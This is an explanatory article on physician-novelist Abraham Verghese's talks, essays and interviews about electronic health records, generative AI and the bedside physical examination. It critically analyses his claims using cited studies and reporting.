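# Abraham Verghese's talks and interviews on generative AI in medicine

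## The 2018 JAMA article and the argument behind it

Abraham Verghese is a physician and novelist at Stanford University who has argued since 2008 that computers draw doctors away from their patients. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he began to speak about generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound from patterns in large amounts of data. He hopes that better tools will take over doctors' clerical work, but doubts that any tool can replace a doctor's attention or touch. He had published both views in January 2018, with two Stanford colleagues, in a two-page opinion article in the medical journal JAMA.

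Verghese grew up in Addis Ababa, the son of Indian educators, and started medical school in Ethiopia before fleeing a military dictatorship in the 1970s. He worked as a hospital orderly in New Jersey, took his medical degree in India, and later cared for AIDS patients in rural Tennessee when doctors had almost nothing to give them. In *A physician who advocates for the power of human touch over technology* (2025), Ebrahimji quotes him on what he learned in those years: "We learned what it meant to heal when we could not cure." He drew on that work for his memoir *My Own Country* (1994), then wrote two bestselling novels, *Cutting for Stone* (2009) and *The Covenant of Water* (2023). An infectious disease specialist, he joined Stanford in 2007 and heads its Presence Center, which studies human connection in medicine, according to his profile at CASBS, a Stanford center for the behavioral sciences.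 He also leads Stanford Medicine 25, a program that teaches how to examine patients at the bedside by looking, touching, tapping and listening. According to the Stanford Department of Medicine, the program began because he and two colleagues, John Kugler and Brooke Cotter, were worried in 2008 that new interns had weak examination skills.

### The electronic record and the iPatient

An electronic health record (EHR) is the computer system in which US clinicians enter notes, orders, results and billing data. A 2009 federal law offered money to those who installed one, and adoption rose from 7 percent that year to 81 percent in 2019, according to Ho, Dulas and colleagues (2025), in *EHRs, iPatients, and Clinician Well-Being*. EHRs put a patient's history and test results in one place, but they also gave doctors a lot of typing. Doctors now enter orders on a screen that they once gave aloud,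 and order entry takes about 12 percent of the time primary care doctors spend in the EHR. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians spent nearly half of the clinic day in the EHR and 27 percent of it face to face with patients. For each hour with patients, primary care doctors spent almost two on the record, plus another hour or two at home. Researchers call this the documentation burden.

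Verghese described the problem before most of the country had electronic health records. In a December 2008 essay for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, he recalled his first day in charge of a ward team at Stanford. The team had gathered in a room full of monitors, which he called the "bunker," and he suggested that they go and see the patients instead. He coined the word "iPatient" for the patient as represented in the computer, which gets the attention owed to the person in the bed. He wrote that the iPatient's blood counts are "tracked and trended like a Dow Jones Index," while the real patients "keep the beds warm." White quotes both lines in *Don't let 'iPatient' detract from hands-on medicine, Stanford author/educator urges* (2009).

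In the full essay, which also appeared in Polish as *Szok kulturowy* (2010), Verghese described how mistakes arise. Emergency staff run the tests and settle on a diagnosis, so the ward team sees a complete iPatient long before it sees the person. If nobody then examines the body carefully, the first diagnosis stands. A team treats pneumonia because the chest X-ray shows shadows, although swollen feet and bulging neck veins point to heart failure. An intern reports small masses in the abdomen that are actually lumps under the skin, also present on the chest and thighs. The software makes some of this worse. Doctors copy a diagnosis from note to note until a trivial finding looks serious, and recording a normal heart exam takes one click on a template, while changing the template's wording takes more effort.

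Verghese's examples are a teacher's anecdotes. He gave no rate for such errors, and he conceded that nobody knew their consequences and that some physical signs help a doctor less than others. The time studies do not supply the missing evidence, because the best-known figures come from outpatient clinics and he was writing about a hospital ward. He did not blame the machines. "The fault is ours as teachers of medicine," he wrote, arguing that trainees had stopped acquiring bedside skill because senior doctors had stopped demanding it.

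Robert Wachter, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, answered within days in *Can the physical examination save us from the dehumanization of medicine?* (The Health Care Blog, 2009). He wrote that Verghese had "nailed the diagnosis but not the treatment." The objection has force because a resident who examines patients well still has to fill in the record, and better teaching doesn't shorten that job.

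Verghese's case for the physical examination always rested on more than diagnosis. In *Two Souls Intertwined*, a lecture at the University of Utah, Verghese (2012) described a woman whom a nursing home had sent to the hospital after a possible seizure. Her scan showed no cause, she had recovered, and the team wanted to send her back. A resident warned him that the woman's daughter, a lawyer, was unhappy with that plan. Verghese tested the mother's strength, reflexes and sensation while the daughter watched, then explained the plan to the daughter, who said, "Okay." He admitted that the scan held more information than his hands could gather, but he thought the examination created trust, and he called it a ritual for that reason.

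The story doesn't prove that the reflex hammer changed the daughter's mind, because Verghese also gave her a clear explanation, which may have been enough. But the claim matters for everything he later said about AI. If part of an examination's value lies in the ritual, a machine that diagnosed perfectly would not replace that part of the doctor's work. In the same lecture, Verghese also described a patient whom technology reassured. A laborer with a liver abscess was getting better but stayed frightened until Verghese showed him scans of the abscess shrinking. Technology, Verghese said, might be part of the solution as well as part of the problem.

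### A partnership with the machine

*What This Computer Needs Is a Physician* (Verghese, Shah and Harrington, 2018) applied this thinking to AI. Verghese wrote it with Nigam Shah and Robert Harrington, from the same Stanford department, so none of its sentences can be attributed to him alone. The fullest account of the article is *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Patient Care*, from Stanford Medicine 25, Verghese's own bedside program. It quotes the main passages with approval and is the source of the wording used here.

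The three begin with the EHR as a warning, writing that such systems "serve their frontline users quite poorly." According to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, they blamed developers who build with little input from doctors, which can have unintended consequences that contribute to burnout. Vendors had little market incentive to change. In a usability survey that Ho and colleagues cite, EHRs scored in the bottom 9 percent across industries, yet the two largest vendors raised their combined market share from 34 to 56 percent between 2012 and 2021. Health systems choose the software, but clinicians have to use it. AI alone does not change this, so the warning applies to it too.

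AI could repeat the failure or give physicians time back. The authors hope for extra time, which they expect would allow not only more kindness but also better records. Physicians could "record, and accurately register, more phenotypes and more nuance," a phenotype being an observable trait of the patient. Ten years earlier, in the iPatient essay, Verghese had proposed that doctors treat an enlarged spleen or a distended neck vein as a biomarker, on a par with a calcium level. A model learns from what clinicians enter, even if that is "normal heart" recorded with one click. The bedside examination therefore becomes a source of better data for the model, which gives defenders of old skills an argument that computer scientists can use.

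In the article's best-known sentence, Verghese and his coauthors propose that the machine should predict, with "demonstrably higher" accuracy, while "the human explains and decides on action." Fierce Healthcare reports the example of life expectancy. Doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live, and a model trained on large numbers of records can do better. If such a model gives a patient a high chance of dying within the year, somebody still has to find out what the patient wants before deciding whether to offer another round of treatment or talk about care at home. The model may also be a black box, whose reasons nobody can inspect. Verghese and his coauthors accept that such a model can lead to good decisions, provided that people supply the "societal, clinical and personal context."

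They conclude that physicians must "guide, oversee and monitor" the adoption of AI. In the abstract, they go further and state that AI will "always need guidance by physicians" if it is to improve care, which is a strong claim for a two-page article. It could hold as a rule about who should answer for a patient's treatment, however good the software became. But a forecast that doctors will keep improving on the software's advice needs evidence, and the argument about context supplies only a reason to expect such evidence.

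### What "AI" meant in 2018

In medicine at that time, AI mostly meant prediction. Engineers trained models on past records or images to return a probability or a label, such as a patient's chance of coming back within a month or "probable tumor" for a scan. In a typical study, published in *Nature Medicine* in early 2019, a model drew on 101.6 million data points from more than 1.3 million pediatric visits and compared well with pediatricians at diagnosing common childhood illnesses, according to Health Populi's *Deep human interactions the antidote to more AI in health care* (2019). By 2026 the term was much broader. *The augmented physician* (2026) uses it for risk models, automated documentation tools and large language models. Large language models, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, are trained on text to predict and produce language.

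Some of the 2018 premises depend on the older meaning. "Demonstrably higher accuracy" makes sense for a forecast that events can confirm or refute, such as a date of death. It is much harder to apply to a clinic note or a conversation, where two good doctors might produce different versions. The article also leaves explanation to the human, and hardly anyone would have objected in 2018, because risk models then produced only a number.

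The article's hope that AI would give doctors back time was a poor fit for predictive models. A model that predicts survival might spare a doctor some tests or searching, but it doesn't reduce the burden of documentation. Generative AI software that could draft the record came later, which made the hope more plausible but weakened the case for the article's division of labor. The warning about design applies to any type of AI.

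### Whether explaining and deciding stay human

Deciding looks like the safer of the doctor's two roles. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* (2026), a review of research, finds that physicians still weigh the values at stake and authorize the final treatment. But that authority can be little more than formal. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* (2026) describes doctors who trust an algorithm instead of their own reading of the data because redoing its analysis would take too long. In prognosis, software might identify the people at risk, leaving the doctor to find them and discuss the options. The paper describes where practice could go, but doesn't count how many doctors work this way.

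Verghese and his co-authors distinguished predicting from deciding, but the two overlap in a case from the fieldwork in *Redefining intelligence* (2025). A dermatologist in the Netherlands looks at a skin photograph to which an algorithm has given a high, red score. He zooms in and says he wants to see the patient in person before doing anything else, though he cannot say exactly why. The score has already shaped what he looks at, and he has begun to judge its accuracy as well as what to do about it. The researcher concludes that neither doctor nor machine makes such decisions alone. A few observed cases don't show how often doctors correct a score and how often they defer to it.

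If doctors are too hopeful about survival, as in the article's example, that hope can also affect their treatment decisions. A doctor who reads a model's forecast of six months but privately believes the patient has a year may press for treatment that the forecast would have ruled out. When the model is more accurate, a doctor needs more than a feeling to overrule it, such as facts missing from the record or the patient's wishes. The formula works if doctors contribute those and leave the prediction to the model, which is hard for people trained to trust their own judgment.

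The argument is weaker on explaining predictions to patients. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a systematic review, recommends that doctors tell patients when a prediction came from AI and what it means in their case, much as they explain side effects. When the model is a black box, doctors can explain what a forecast implies for the patient but not why the model made it.

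Large language models can now give the first kind of explanation too. Anyone can ask one what a test result means, get an answer in plain words, and ask follow-up questions. The answer may be wrong, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. But in 2018 explaining fell to doctors partly because no machine could do it. The case for leaving it to doctors now has to be that they do it better, or that patients want to hear such things from a person, and studies of current tools can test both claims.

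By 2018, Verghese was claiming a somewhat smaller role for the doctor than he had four years earlier. Wachter interviewed him in April 2014 for *The Digital Doctor* and reports, in the chapter *Can Computers Replace the Physician's Brain?*, that he stressed the doctor's essential role in both diagnosis and counseling. The 2018 article, which he co-wrote, left prediction to the machine wherever it proved more accurate. This did not reverse his earlier position, because diagnosis involves more than prediction.

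### The clerical worker and the human side of care

Verghese's next essay, *How Tech Can Turn Doctors into Clerical Workers*, ran in the *New York Times Magazine* in May 2018. The National Academy of Medicine's summary says it is about the threat that electronic health records (EHRs) and machine learning pose to doctors' judgment and well-being. Verghese credited EHRs with reducing medication errors and making notes legible, but objected that their makers never understood the rituals of care or the people who would use the records. He made the same complaint to the Association of American Medical Colleges, where he called the EHR "a great boon" but doctors "the highest paid clerical workers in the hospital."

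Radiology Business' *Op-ed* (2018) covered the essay under a headline that said, in the outlet's words, that physicians were to blame. The quotations it prints are more useful because they help explain what "the human decides" means. Verghese sees clinical judgment as more than handling "the avalanche of blood work, imaging and lab tests." A doctor also has to understand where the patient is in life and in the disease, what the family is like, and "how much they want done." Much of that never reaches the record, so a model trained on records would miss it.

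In December he returned to this part of the work in "Humanizing Artificial Intelligence," again for JAMA, written with Sonoo Thadaney Israni, the Presence Center's executive director. They listed qualities that people want in those who care for them, including empathy and courage, and asked how AI might help clinicians "nurture and protect" these. In the accompanying podcast, Verghese imagined tools that would draw on earlier visits, social media and other sources to tell doctors, before they see a patient, what matters to that patient and who is close to them (Hansen, 2018, *Can artificial intelligence help doctors with the human side of medicine?*). He said medicine has detailed codes for genomes and bills but none for the varieties of human beings.

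The proposal fits poorly with Verghese's concern about the iPatient. A doctor with such a briefing would again see a portrait on a screen before meeting the patient, and this portrait would include things the patient never chose to tell a doctor. Verghese's answer, as far as he gave one, was that the doctor would walk in "better prepared to connect." That may be true if the portrait prompts the doctor to ask questions, but a doctor who takes it for knowledge has less reason to ask. Israni raised a related danger in the same conversation, that developers who measure what is easy to measure can produce "very clean, beautiful algorithmic solutions" and make inequities worse. She was worried about people the data leave out, but her concern also applies to a portrait of one person, because software can collect a patient's posts far more easily than it can learn what the patient fears.

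## The 2023 interviews and the 2024 Stanford graduation speech

Unlike the predictive models of 2018, ChatGPT could write and hold a conversation. Within seconds it gave answers that seemed "nearly indistinguishable" from a person's, according to the 2025 medical journal article *Artificial intelligence and medicine*. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, less than six months after ChatGPT, Lee, deBronkart and Farr write in *Empowering patients and healthcare consumers in the age of generative AI*.

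In 2023 Verghese was promoting his novel *The Covenant of Water*, and AI was mostly a side topic in his interviews. In May he discussed the novel with Michael Berkwits, an editor at JAMA, in a two-part podcast. AI in literature was among the topics of both parts, *The Covenant of Water* and *Physician as Writer*. In October the economist Steve Levitt interviewed him for *Abraham Verghese Thinks Medicine Can Do Better* (2023), about healing, curing and the hours doctors spend on electronic records.

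He also co-hosted Medscape's podcast *Medicine and the Machine* with the cardiologist Eric Topol. In July they talked with Robert Wachter, who had answered the iPatient essay in 2009, for the episode *Bob Wachter's Viral Tweet and Thoughts on AI in Medicine* (2023). The show released three other episodes on AI that year, and it's easy to attribute other people's opinions in them to Verghese. Medscape credits the February episode, "How AI and Chatbots Can Make Us Healers Again," to Topol and Aaron Neinstein of the University of California, San Francisco, although the title sounds like something Verghese would say. Topol's guests were Isaac Kohane in June and Adam Rodman in October. The podcast ended in November with an episode on convalescence.

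### "Quasi art"

That same month, a reporter for The Week asked Verghese by video call whether AI would take over people's jobs (*Need art to make meaning of our lives, technology to boil coffee*, 2023). He laughed, said it would do a lot of things, and turned to art. He said AI is "neither artificial, nor is it intelligent" and was "parasitising" what writers like him had already made, and he mentioned a movement to get writers paid for it. He expected AI to produce plenty of "interesting quasi art," but thought that people respond to individuals making art. He wasn't sure that art made by technology could move anyone, "except in the abstracts."

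The complaint about parasitism concerns who supplied the material and who should get the money. It doesn't show that the result is bad, since a model trained entirely on other people's novels could still write a good page. It also seems at odds with the 2018 article, in which Verghese and his coauthors welcomed models that learn from doctors' notes, which are other people's work too. Perhaps the difference is that a model trained on clinical notes helps to treat patients, while one trained on novels competes with the novelists. That's a reasonable distinction, but it depends on what people use the model for.

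His other claim, that people respond to a human maker, is hard to reconcile with his own account of reading. Earlier in the interview he borrowed Proust's idea that a novel is an optical instrument through which readers examine themselves. He said readers make their own "mental movie" from the words, which is why the letters he gets about his book are all different. If readers contribute that much, a machine's words might prompt a mental movie too, at least in a reader who didn't know where they came from. Verghese could reply that knowing matters, and that a reader who learned the truth would feel cheated. That reply would be close to his view of the bedside examination as a ritual.

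He didn't draw that parallel in the interview or say anything about AI in the clinic. When the reporter asked whether people are too much in awe of technology, he talked about scans. He said doctors in India and America were becoming "so enamoured with the data" that they could spend a patient's money destructively when the patient needed someone to listen. He spoke about AI that day as a novelist, so his remarks are weak evidence of what he thought a language model could do for a doctor.

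### Innate intelligence

In June 2024 he gave the graduation speech at his own medical school, Stanford, which published it as *Abraham Verghese implores Stanford School of Medicine graduates to listen* (Verghese, 2024). He began by describing his two walks to work, one along an outdoor display of 347 panels on milestones in science and the other past a garden of Rodin sculptures. He thought the scientists, like Rodin, had worked and failed for years before suddenly seeing what they had been missing. His examples were Einstein, who wondered on a trolley in Bern what the town clock would show if the trolley moved at the speed of light, and Mendeleev, who said he saw the periodic table in a dream.

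Verghese had four or five such moments himself in the ten years he spent on *The Covenant of Water*. Seven years in, he saw an ending completely different from the one he had plotted, and could then go back and make every sentence lead toward it. Writers call this a visit from the muse, and Verghese said he believed in it even though it was illogical and unscientific. He said the words come from the subconscious, where a person glimpses "a truth living inside you."

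In his 2024 Stanford graduation speech, Verghese said that a career has an outward course, marked by ceremonies, and an inward one, on which people find their own truth. He called the guide for the inward course "innate intelligence," or "I.I." He told the graduates that they had subscribed to it at birth and needn't pay OpenAI or ChatGPT for it, "because they cannot deliver your truth." Later he quoted Hermann Hesse, who wrote in 1919 that no prophet or teacher can relieve a person of the need to look within. Verghese added that apps, hacks and "the golden calf of AI" can't either, referring to the idol that the Israelites worship in the Book of Exodus.

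These remarks are about self-knowledge. Even if OpenAI built a model that diagnosed better than every doctor at the ceremony, the graduates would still have to work out what sort of doctors they wanted to be. Verghese didn't mention any patients, and the speech gives no reason to expect a model to misread a scan or write a bad note, so it is a mistake to cite the golden calf as his verdict on medical AI. A year later, Ebrahimji wrote that he had urged the graduates to let their innate intelligence guide them. Her summary left out AI, which seems fair because he used it mainly as a contrast.

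His examples blur the point, though. Mendeleev's table is a fact about chemistry that another person, or a machine with the right data, could have found, whereas no fact about the world settles how Verghese's novel should end. He didn't separate the two when he described the inner truth as one about "how the world is, how people are." If innate intelligence is a talent for discovery, then saying that OpenAI can't supply it is a forecast about software that evidence could prove wrong. If it means knowing one's own mind, tests of a model are irrelevant to the claim. The second reading is better because only it fits the phrase "your truth" and the advice that follows.

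Even then, "cannot deliver" leaves room for help. People often find out what they want because a friend asked a good question, and a chatbot can ask questions too. Verghese recommended being alone, and then walking, praying, meditating or writing for 20 minutes without stopping. He didn't consider whether someone might do that writing in a conversation with a chatbot. But his list puts AI next to teachers, and he is a teacher who was giving students advice on how to live. He can't have meant that outside help is useless, only that neither a professor nor a chatbot can do the searching for someone else.

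Verghese warned about distraction. He compared reaching for a phone on waking to reaching for a cigarette, and admitted that he does it too. Within seconds, he said, texts and alerts hijack a person's consciousness, and people stop hearing their own voices. He had similarly told The Week that he feared Instagram would leave readers out of practice at turning words into pictures. A chatbot might well make the problem worse, because it answers at once and a person never has to spend an afternoon thinking about a hard question. Or it might help people who would otherwise have scrolled through the news. The effect depends on how people use it, and Verghese offered no evidence about that.

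### Saved time and new work

The speech's other argument took up only a few sentences but matters more for medicine. Verghese said that email, voicemail, texts, the electronic medical record and WhatsApp each saved time, "but for just a millisecond," because people then used them so much more that they made new work for themselves. He quoted the line "Busy is the new stupid" from Baba Shiv, a colleague at Stanford's business school.

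Economists call this a rebound effect. If a letter takes ten minutes and an email takes two, email saves time only if people write fewer than five times as many messages. They also have to read what everyone else now sends them, which they can't control by writing less themselves.

Verghese gave no figures, and "every one of these" sounds like graduation-speech rhetoric. The electronic record doesn't really fit the pattern either. People send too many emails because sending one is easy, but doctors type more than they used to because hospitals and insurers want more typed. Some tasks that the record made faster have also stayed faster. In AAMCNews' *Erosion of the doctor-patient visit* (2023), an interview from the previous autumn, Verghese called it "tremendously efficient" to have most lab results in one place.

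In that interview, Verghese also gave a different account of where the work came from. He said there were far more financial incentives for testing, technology and efficiency than for building a relationship with a patient. He also said doctors had allowed themselves to be chained to the computer "one keystroke at a time" and needed to take back control of medical decisions from insurers and the government. He had little faith in wellness programs that hand out coffee cards, and said that without a change in how physicians work, burnout "isn't going to get better."

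The two explanations of busyness call for different remedies. Telling graduates to put down the phone and sit quietly makes sense if people make themselves busy, but if an employer or an insurer makes them busy, a first-year resident who gets "unbusy" will just have unfinished notes. Verghese was speaking at a celebration, where few people would want to hear about billing rules, so the change of emphasis may mean little. Still, the 2023 explanation fits the electronic record better, and the record is the item on his list that keeps doctors from patients.

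Either explanation is awkward for the hope he shared in 2018, that AI would free doctors' time. If every earlier time-saver filled up the time it saved, there needs to be a reason to expect AI to be different. His bedside program, Stanford Medicine 25, repeated the hope in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and the Gift of Physician Time* endorsed Topol's prediction of "keyboard liberation," in which software turns speech into notes, and said "We share his belief" that AI can create time for physicians to be at the bedside. In January 2020, he and Topol discussed the same idea in an episode of Medicine and the Machine.

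Verghese didn't put the question that way. His list of time-savers doesn't include AI and ends with an open-ended "what's next," and he mentioned the golden calf separately, in the passage about looking within. So it would be wrong to say that he had given up on AI as a way to free doctors' time. He left the conflict between his two statements unresolved.

The obvious test case is the ambient AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. Its advantage over email is that a doctor writes roughly one note per visit, so making notes easier to write doesn't by itself produce more of them. Notes could get longer, though, since software writes long ones as easily as short ones, and somebody would have to read them. The larger risk is that clinics will fill the saved time with more visits. If a scribe saves three minutes on each of a doctor's 20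 daily notes, it frees an hour. Should the clinic use that hour for three more 20-minute visits, the doctor would go home at the same time as before and no patient would get a longer conversation.

Those three extra patients get to see a doctor, which may be worth more than a few added minutes for each of the others. But it isn't the gain Verghese hoped for, and the doctor may have had no say in it.

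Scribes are also gaining new functions. A doctor interviewed in Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening* describes experiments in which the tool detects from the conversation that a patient needs a chest X-ray and prepares the order for "review and approval." That could spare the doctor some clicking, but the doctor has to check each order, and there will be many if the tool proposes them freely. Researchers have since timed doctors who use scribes, and those measurements are a better guide than the history of email.

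Verghese's advice in the speech was to "give the time you supposedly saved back to you," for a walk or some quiet. In 2018 the time was meant for patients. The two aims can support each other, because a rested doctor may listen better, but the same minutes can't go to both, and in most hospitals the person who draws up the schedule also has a say in how they are used.

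## The AMA keynote on clerical work and the physical examination

Five months before the graduation speech, Verghese talked about doctors' time in his keynote at the State Advocacy Summit of the American Medical Association (AMA), where physician leaders and medical society staff discuss what to ask of state governments. Garvey's report of the speech for the AMA's website, *AI cannot—and must not—replace the physician's caring touch*, doesn't give a date, but an issue of the AMA's newsletter, *Dec. 1, 2023* (2023), announced Verghese as the speaker for January 11 to 13, 2024.

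Verghese began with his usual complaint about clerical work, which he put at "up to two hours entering data" for each hour with patients. He said things had to change because "there are better tools out there," adding that "the Stone Age did not end because people ran out of stones," but he didn't ask for less technology.

The comparison overlooks that doctors seldom choose their own record system, whereas someone who traded a stone axe for a bronze one was choosing a tool for their own use. Verghese seems to have understood this, since he told an audience of lobbyists and medical leaders to push back against clumsy records and press for technology that lightens their work.

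He also described the history of the physical examination, which the typing had displaced. Before about 1819, he said, most care came from barber-surgeons who cupped, bled and purged people without trying to diagnose anything, and would "pull a tooth if you wanted to." Then doctors adopted the stethoscope and percussion, which means tapping the body and listening to the sound, and could work out which organ was diseased in a living patient. In *The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine*, a chapter of the textbook *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, Verghese and McGee (2025) call percussion "the ultrasound of its day" and trace it to Leopold Auenbrugger, a Viennese doctor. His father, an innkeeper, tapped wine casks to find out how full they were, and in 1761 Auenbrugger published a way to find fluid in the chest by the same method.

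Verghese then turned to the iPatient and the shift of doctors' attention to the computer. But his account of medical history makes it harder to defend the physical examination. Doctors adopted it because it was a better tool than cupping, so the Stone Age remark could apply to the reflex hammer as well as to the electronic record. He gave the AMA two reasons to keep examining patients by hand after better instruments arrive.

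### What he said about AI

Garvey quotes no remarks by Verghese that mention AI. She writes that he believes AI can advance medicine if doctors organize to make technology work for them, but the wording is hers, and she quotes no example of a "better tool." The phrase "must not replace" comes from her headline. The AMA has used similar language independently of Verghese. Its article *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component* quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, then chair of its board, telling another of these summits that medicine has a human component "which cannot be replaced."

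Verghese was similarly general when he spoke to a health insurance conference later in 2024. SmartBrief's *AHIP 2024* (2024) quotes him on "a technological revolution with human connection" and reports his warning that relationships could get lost in it. He doesn't appear to have said anything in print about ambient AI scribes or about the large language models that doctors and patients ask for possible diagnoses. He may have discussed them on his podcast, which ran for a year after ChatGPT came out. An AI scribe would fit his description of a better tool, but that is an inference from his complaint about typing, not an endorsement he made in the keynote.

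### The missed findings

Verghese first defends the physical examination by arguing that doctors who skip it make mistakes. He told the AMA about a study he had worked on, in which most of the errors happened simply because nobody had examined the patient. He said readers can't tell this from the chart because "every drop-down box is filled."

For that study, *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors* (2015), Verghese, Charlton and colleagues collected physicians' accounts of errors caused by inadequate physical examinations. From February to June 2011 they ran an 11-question survey by email and social media, open to doctors of any specialty in any country. Co-author John Ioannidis says in Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam* that it went to 5,000 physicians. They received 208 usable accounts. In 63 percent of them the doctor had not done the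 examination, in 14 percent the doctor found the right sign but misread it, and in 11 percent the doctor missed the sign or didn't look for it. About three quarters of the accounts involved a missed or delayed diagnosis, and 42 percent involved late treatment or none. Most often two physicians had missed the same finding. Most of the oversights were discovered within five days, but 66 took longer.

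The list of findings in Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam* (2016) is more persuasive than the percentages. Doctors missed a gunshot entrance wound in an emergency room and a watch battery in a child's navel. They mistook a pregnancy for constipation and diagnosed appendicitis in someone who had an appendectomy scar. Hernias and breast masses appear repeatedly. Few of these findings required expert skill with a stethoscope, and the researchers estimated that more careful examination of the skin, abdomen, groin and genitals could have prevented half of the oversights.

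The stories can't be used to work out how often this happens, though. As Relias Media's *Why We Can't Allow Physical Exam Skills to Languish* makes clear, the researchers asked specifically for oversights. They didn't count the patients whom the same doctors examined properly, so they couldn't turn the 208 stories into an error rate. Dividing 208 by the 5,000 invitations would give only the rate at which doctors sent in a usable story. The 63 percent is a share of these stories, and plain omissions may make up a smaller share of real errors, because a doctor is more likely to remember a bullet hole nobody looked for than a faint murmur that a colleague heard and misjudged. On the other hand, an oversight that nobody discovers produces no story, and there could be a great many of those. In the textbook chapter, Verghese and McGee acknowledge that the evidence consists of "physician-reported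 anecdotes," some of them about other doctors' mistakes.

Two days before the AMA summit opened, Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) covered a study that measured how often diagnostic errors occur. Andrew Auerbach of the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues reviewed a random sample of nearly 2,500 records of hospital patients who had died or gone to intensive care, and found a diagnostic error in 550, about 23 percent. Those patients were unusually sick. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports that earlier studies put the rate anywhere from 5 to 23 percent of hospital patients. But if Verghese is right about the drop-down boxes, a reviewer who works from records will often mistake a skipped examination for a normal one. A careful count of diagnostic errors can therefore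 miss the kind he worries about, and its true frequency remains unknown.

Studies of individual signs provide better evidence that the physical examination is useful for diagnosis. Verghese and McGee point out that some diseases, such as Parkinson's, have no diagnostic scan or blood test, so doctors diagnose them from bedside findings. For other diseases they use the likelihood ratio, which is how often a sign appears in people with the disease divided by how often it appears in similar patients without it. Multiplying the odds of the disease by this ratio gives the odds once the sign is found. For example, a patient with cirrhosis might have a 30 percent chance of a serious lung complication, or odds of 3 to 7. Clubbed fingertips, which a doctor can see by looking at the patient's hand, have a ratio of 4.3 for that complication, so finding them raises the odds to 12.9 to 7, a chance of about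 65 percent.

Some physical signs don't help doctors make a diagnosis. Crackling sounds in the lungs, for example, don't help to show whether a breathless patient has the raised heart pressures of heart failure. Examiners also disagree with each other, and Verghese and McGee think doctors should give up a few traditional maneuvers for that reason. But they point out that people who read X-rays disagree too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, readers looking for the shadows that suggest pneumonia score only 0.38 to 0.58. This is a fair answer to a trainee who thinks scans are objective, but it may become weaker if software comes to read images more consistently than people do.

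### The abdomen after surgery

Verghese gave his other defense of the physical examination in response to a question from the AMA audience. He said a doctor should examine the abdomen after an operation, partly to look for tenderness or an abscess, "but also because the patient expects it." A clean CT scan doesn't replace the examination, he said, because images and reports "are not personal to the patient, compared to your touching." He called the examination a ritual and argued that every ritual transforms something, and that here "the transformation is trust."

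Verghese was making this argument long before ChatGPT. KevinMD's *Privilege of being at patients bedside* (2009) quotes an interview in which he said that patients lose trust when a doctor shortchanges the ritual. He remarked that the Chief Justice could inaugurate a president by email, but "there's a reason we have an inauguration." The textbook chapter describes a medical visit as an ethnographer might see it. In an oddly furnished room, a stranger in a paper gown lets a stranger in a white coat handle their body in ways that would count as assault elsewhere. Patients know this is unusual even when the doctor is bored, and they feel let down by a quick prod of the belly or a stethoscope placed on top of a shirt.

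At the summit Verghese illustrated the point with Luke Fildes's painting *The Doctor*, which caused a sensation when it was first shown in 1891. In it, a physician leans toward a very sick child. Fildes left out the stethoscope, the thermometer and every other instrument of the time, and Verghese thought he did so to avoid distracting from the doctor's "singular attentiveness." That seems right, but the doctor sits watching with his chin on his hand and doesn't touch the child either. The painting is good evidence that people long for a doctor's undivided attention, which Verghese calls presence, but weaker evidence that they need a physical examination.

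The evidence for the ritual is weaker than the evidence for likelihood ratios. Verghese and McGee cite placebo research in which the setting and the examiner's tone of voice changed levels of chemical messengers in the brain. This research supports the idea that manner matters but doesn't isolate the effect of touch. They also write that patients see little of themselves in their own scans. But the frightened laborer in Verghese's Utah lecture calmed down when he saw pictures of his abscess shrinking.

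### If machines become more accurate than the hand

If imaging and AI outperformed the best examiner at every diagnosis, much of the first defense of the physical examination would fail, although more slowly than one might think. In most of the 208 stories nobody had done the examination, and more accurate tests would not fix that. One patient with chest pain had a coronary angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries with injected dye, because a doctor had missed a shingles rash. Software that read the angiogram perfectly would still have missed the rash. Someone has to decide what to scan, and a physical examination is a free, immediate and safe way to help decide.

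Cheaper machines would reduce these practical advantages. If a clinic could harmlessly scan everyone on arrival and photograph their skin, it would miss few groin hernias. Spotting Parkinson's disease might not always require a doctor either, since a camera can record a tremor or a shuffling walk.

The ritual doesn't depend on accuracy, since in the surgical example Verghese examines the patient even though the scan has already found nothing. It does depend on what patients expect, and people who grow up with excellent scanners may expect a scan. It also depends on honesty. Many patients assume that a doctor who presses on their belly is looking for something, whereas nobody thinks an inauguration is a way of finding out who won the election. If the doctor knew that pressing could reveal nothing more, the examination would be a performance, and a patient who found out might trust the doctor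 less. A doctor could avoid this by saying that the scan was clear and then asking where it still hurts. That would keep the attention and the touch, though a nurse could provide both.

So the ritual is the defense that would survive, though it would give less support to the doctor's special role. The AMA has an interest in that role. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA published a framework in August 2026 that lists human connection and clinical judgment among physicians' lasting responsibilities, the same week that an opinion article in JAMA argued that AI is or soon will be better than doctors. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want to "be treated by an LLM" in an emergency room. His question is about what patients want, and even if the model made fewer mistakes than the doctor, some might still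 say no, while others would surely choose the model.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Verghese spoke at a Northwestern University conference on bedside medicine. The schedule in the Center for Bedside Medicine's *Conference in Bedside Medicine* (2025) lists his talk as "Why You Should Read to Your Children and Examine Your Patients." The title suggests the ritual argument, since parents read aloud for more than the plot, but no transcript or summary seems to be public. Another speaker, Courtney Reamer, gave the session "AI at the Bedside."

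*In the Age of AI, Bedside Physical Exam Skills Matter More* (Paulsen, 2026), published on the website of his own bedside program, repeats his AMA remarks. Paulsen quotes him in the present tense, so a reader could easily mistake two-year-old remarks for his view of the latest AI. She also writes that he points to a "rise" in diagnostic errors from poor examinations. Garvey's report contains no such claim, and a single survey from 2011 couldn't show a rise.

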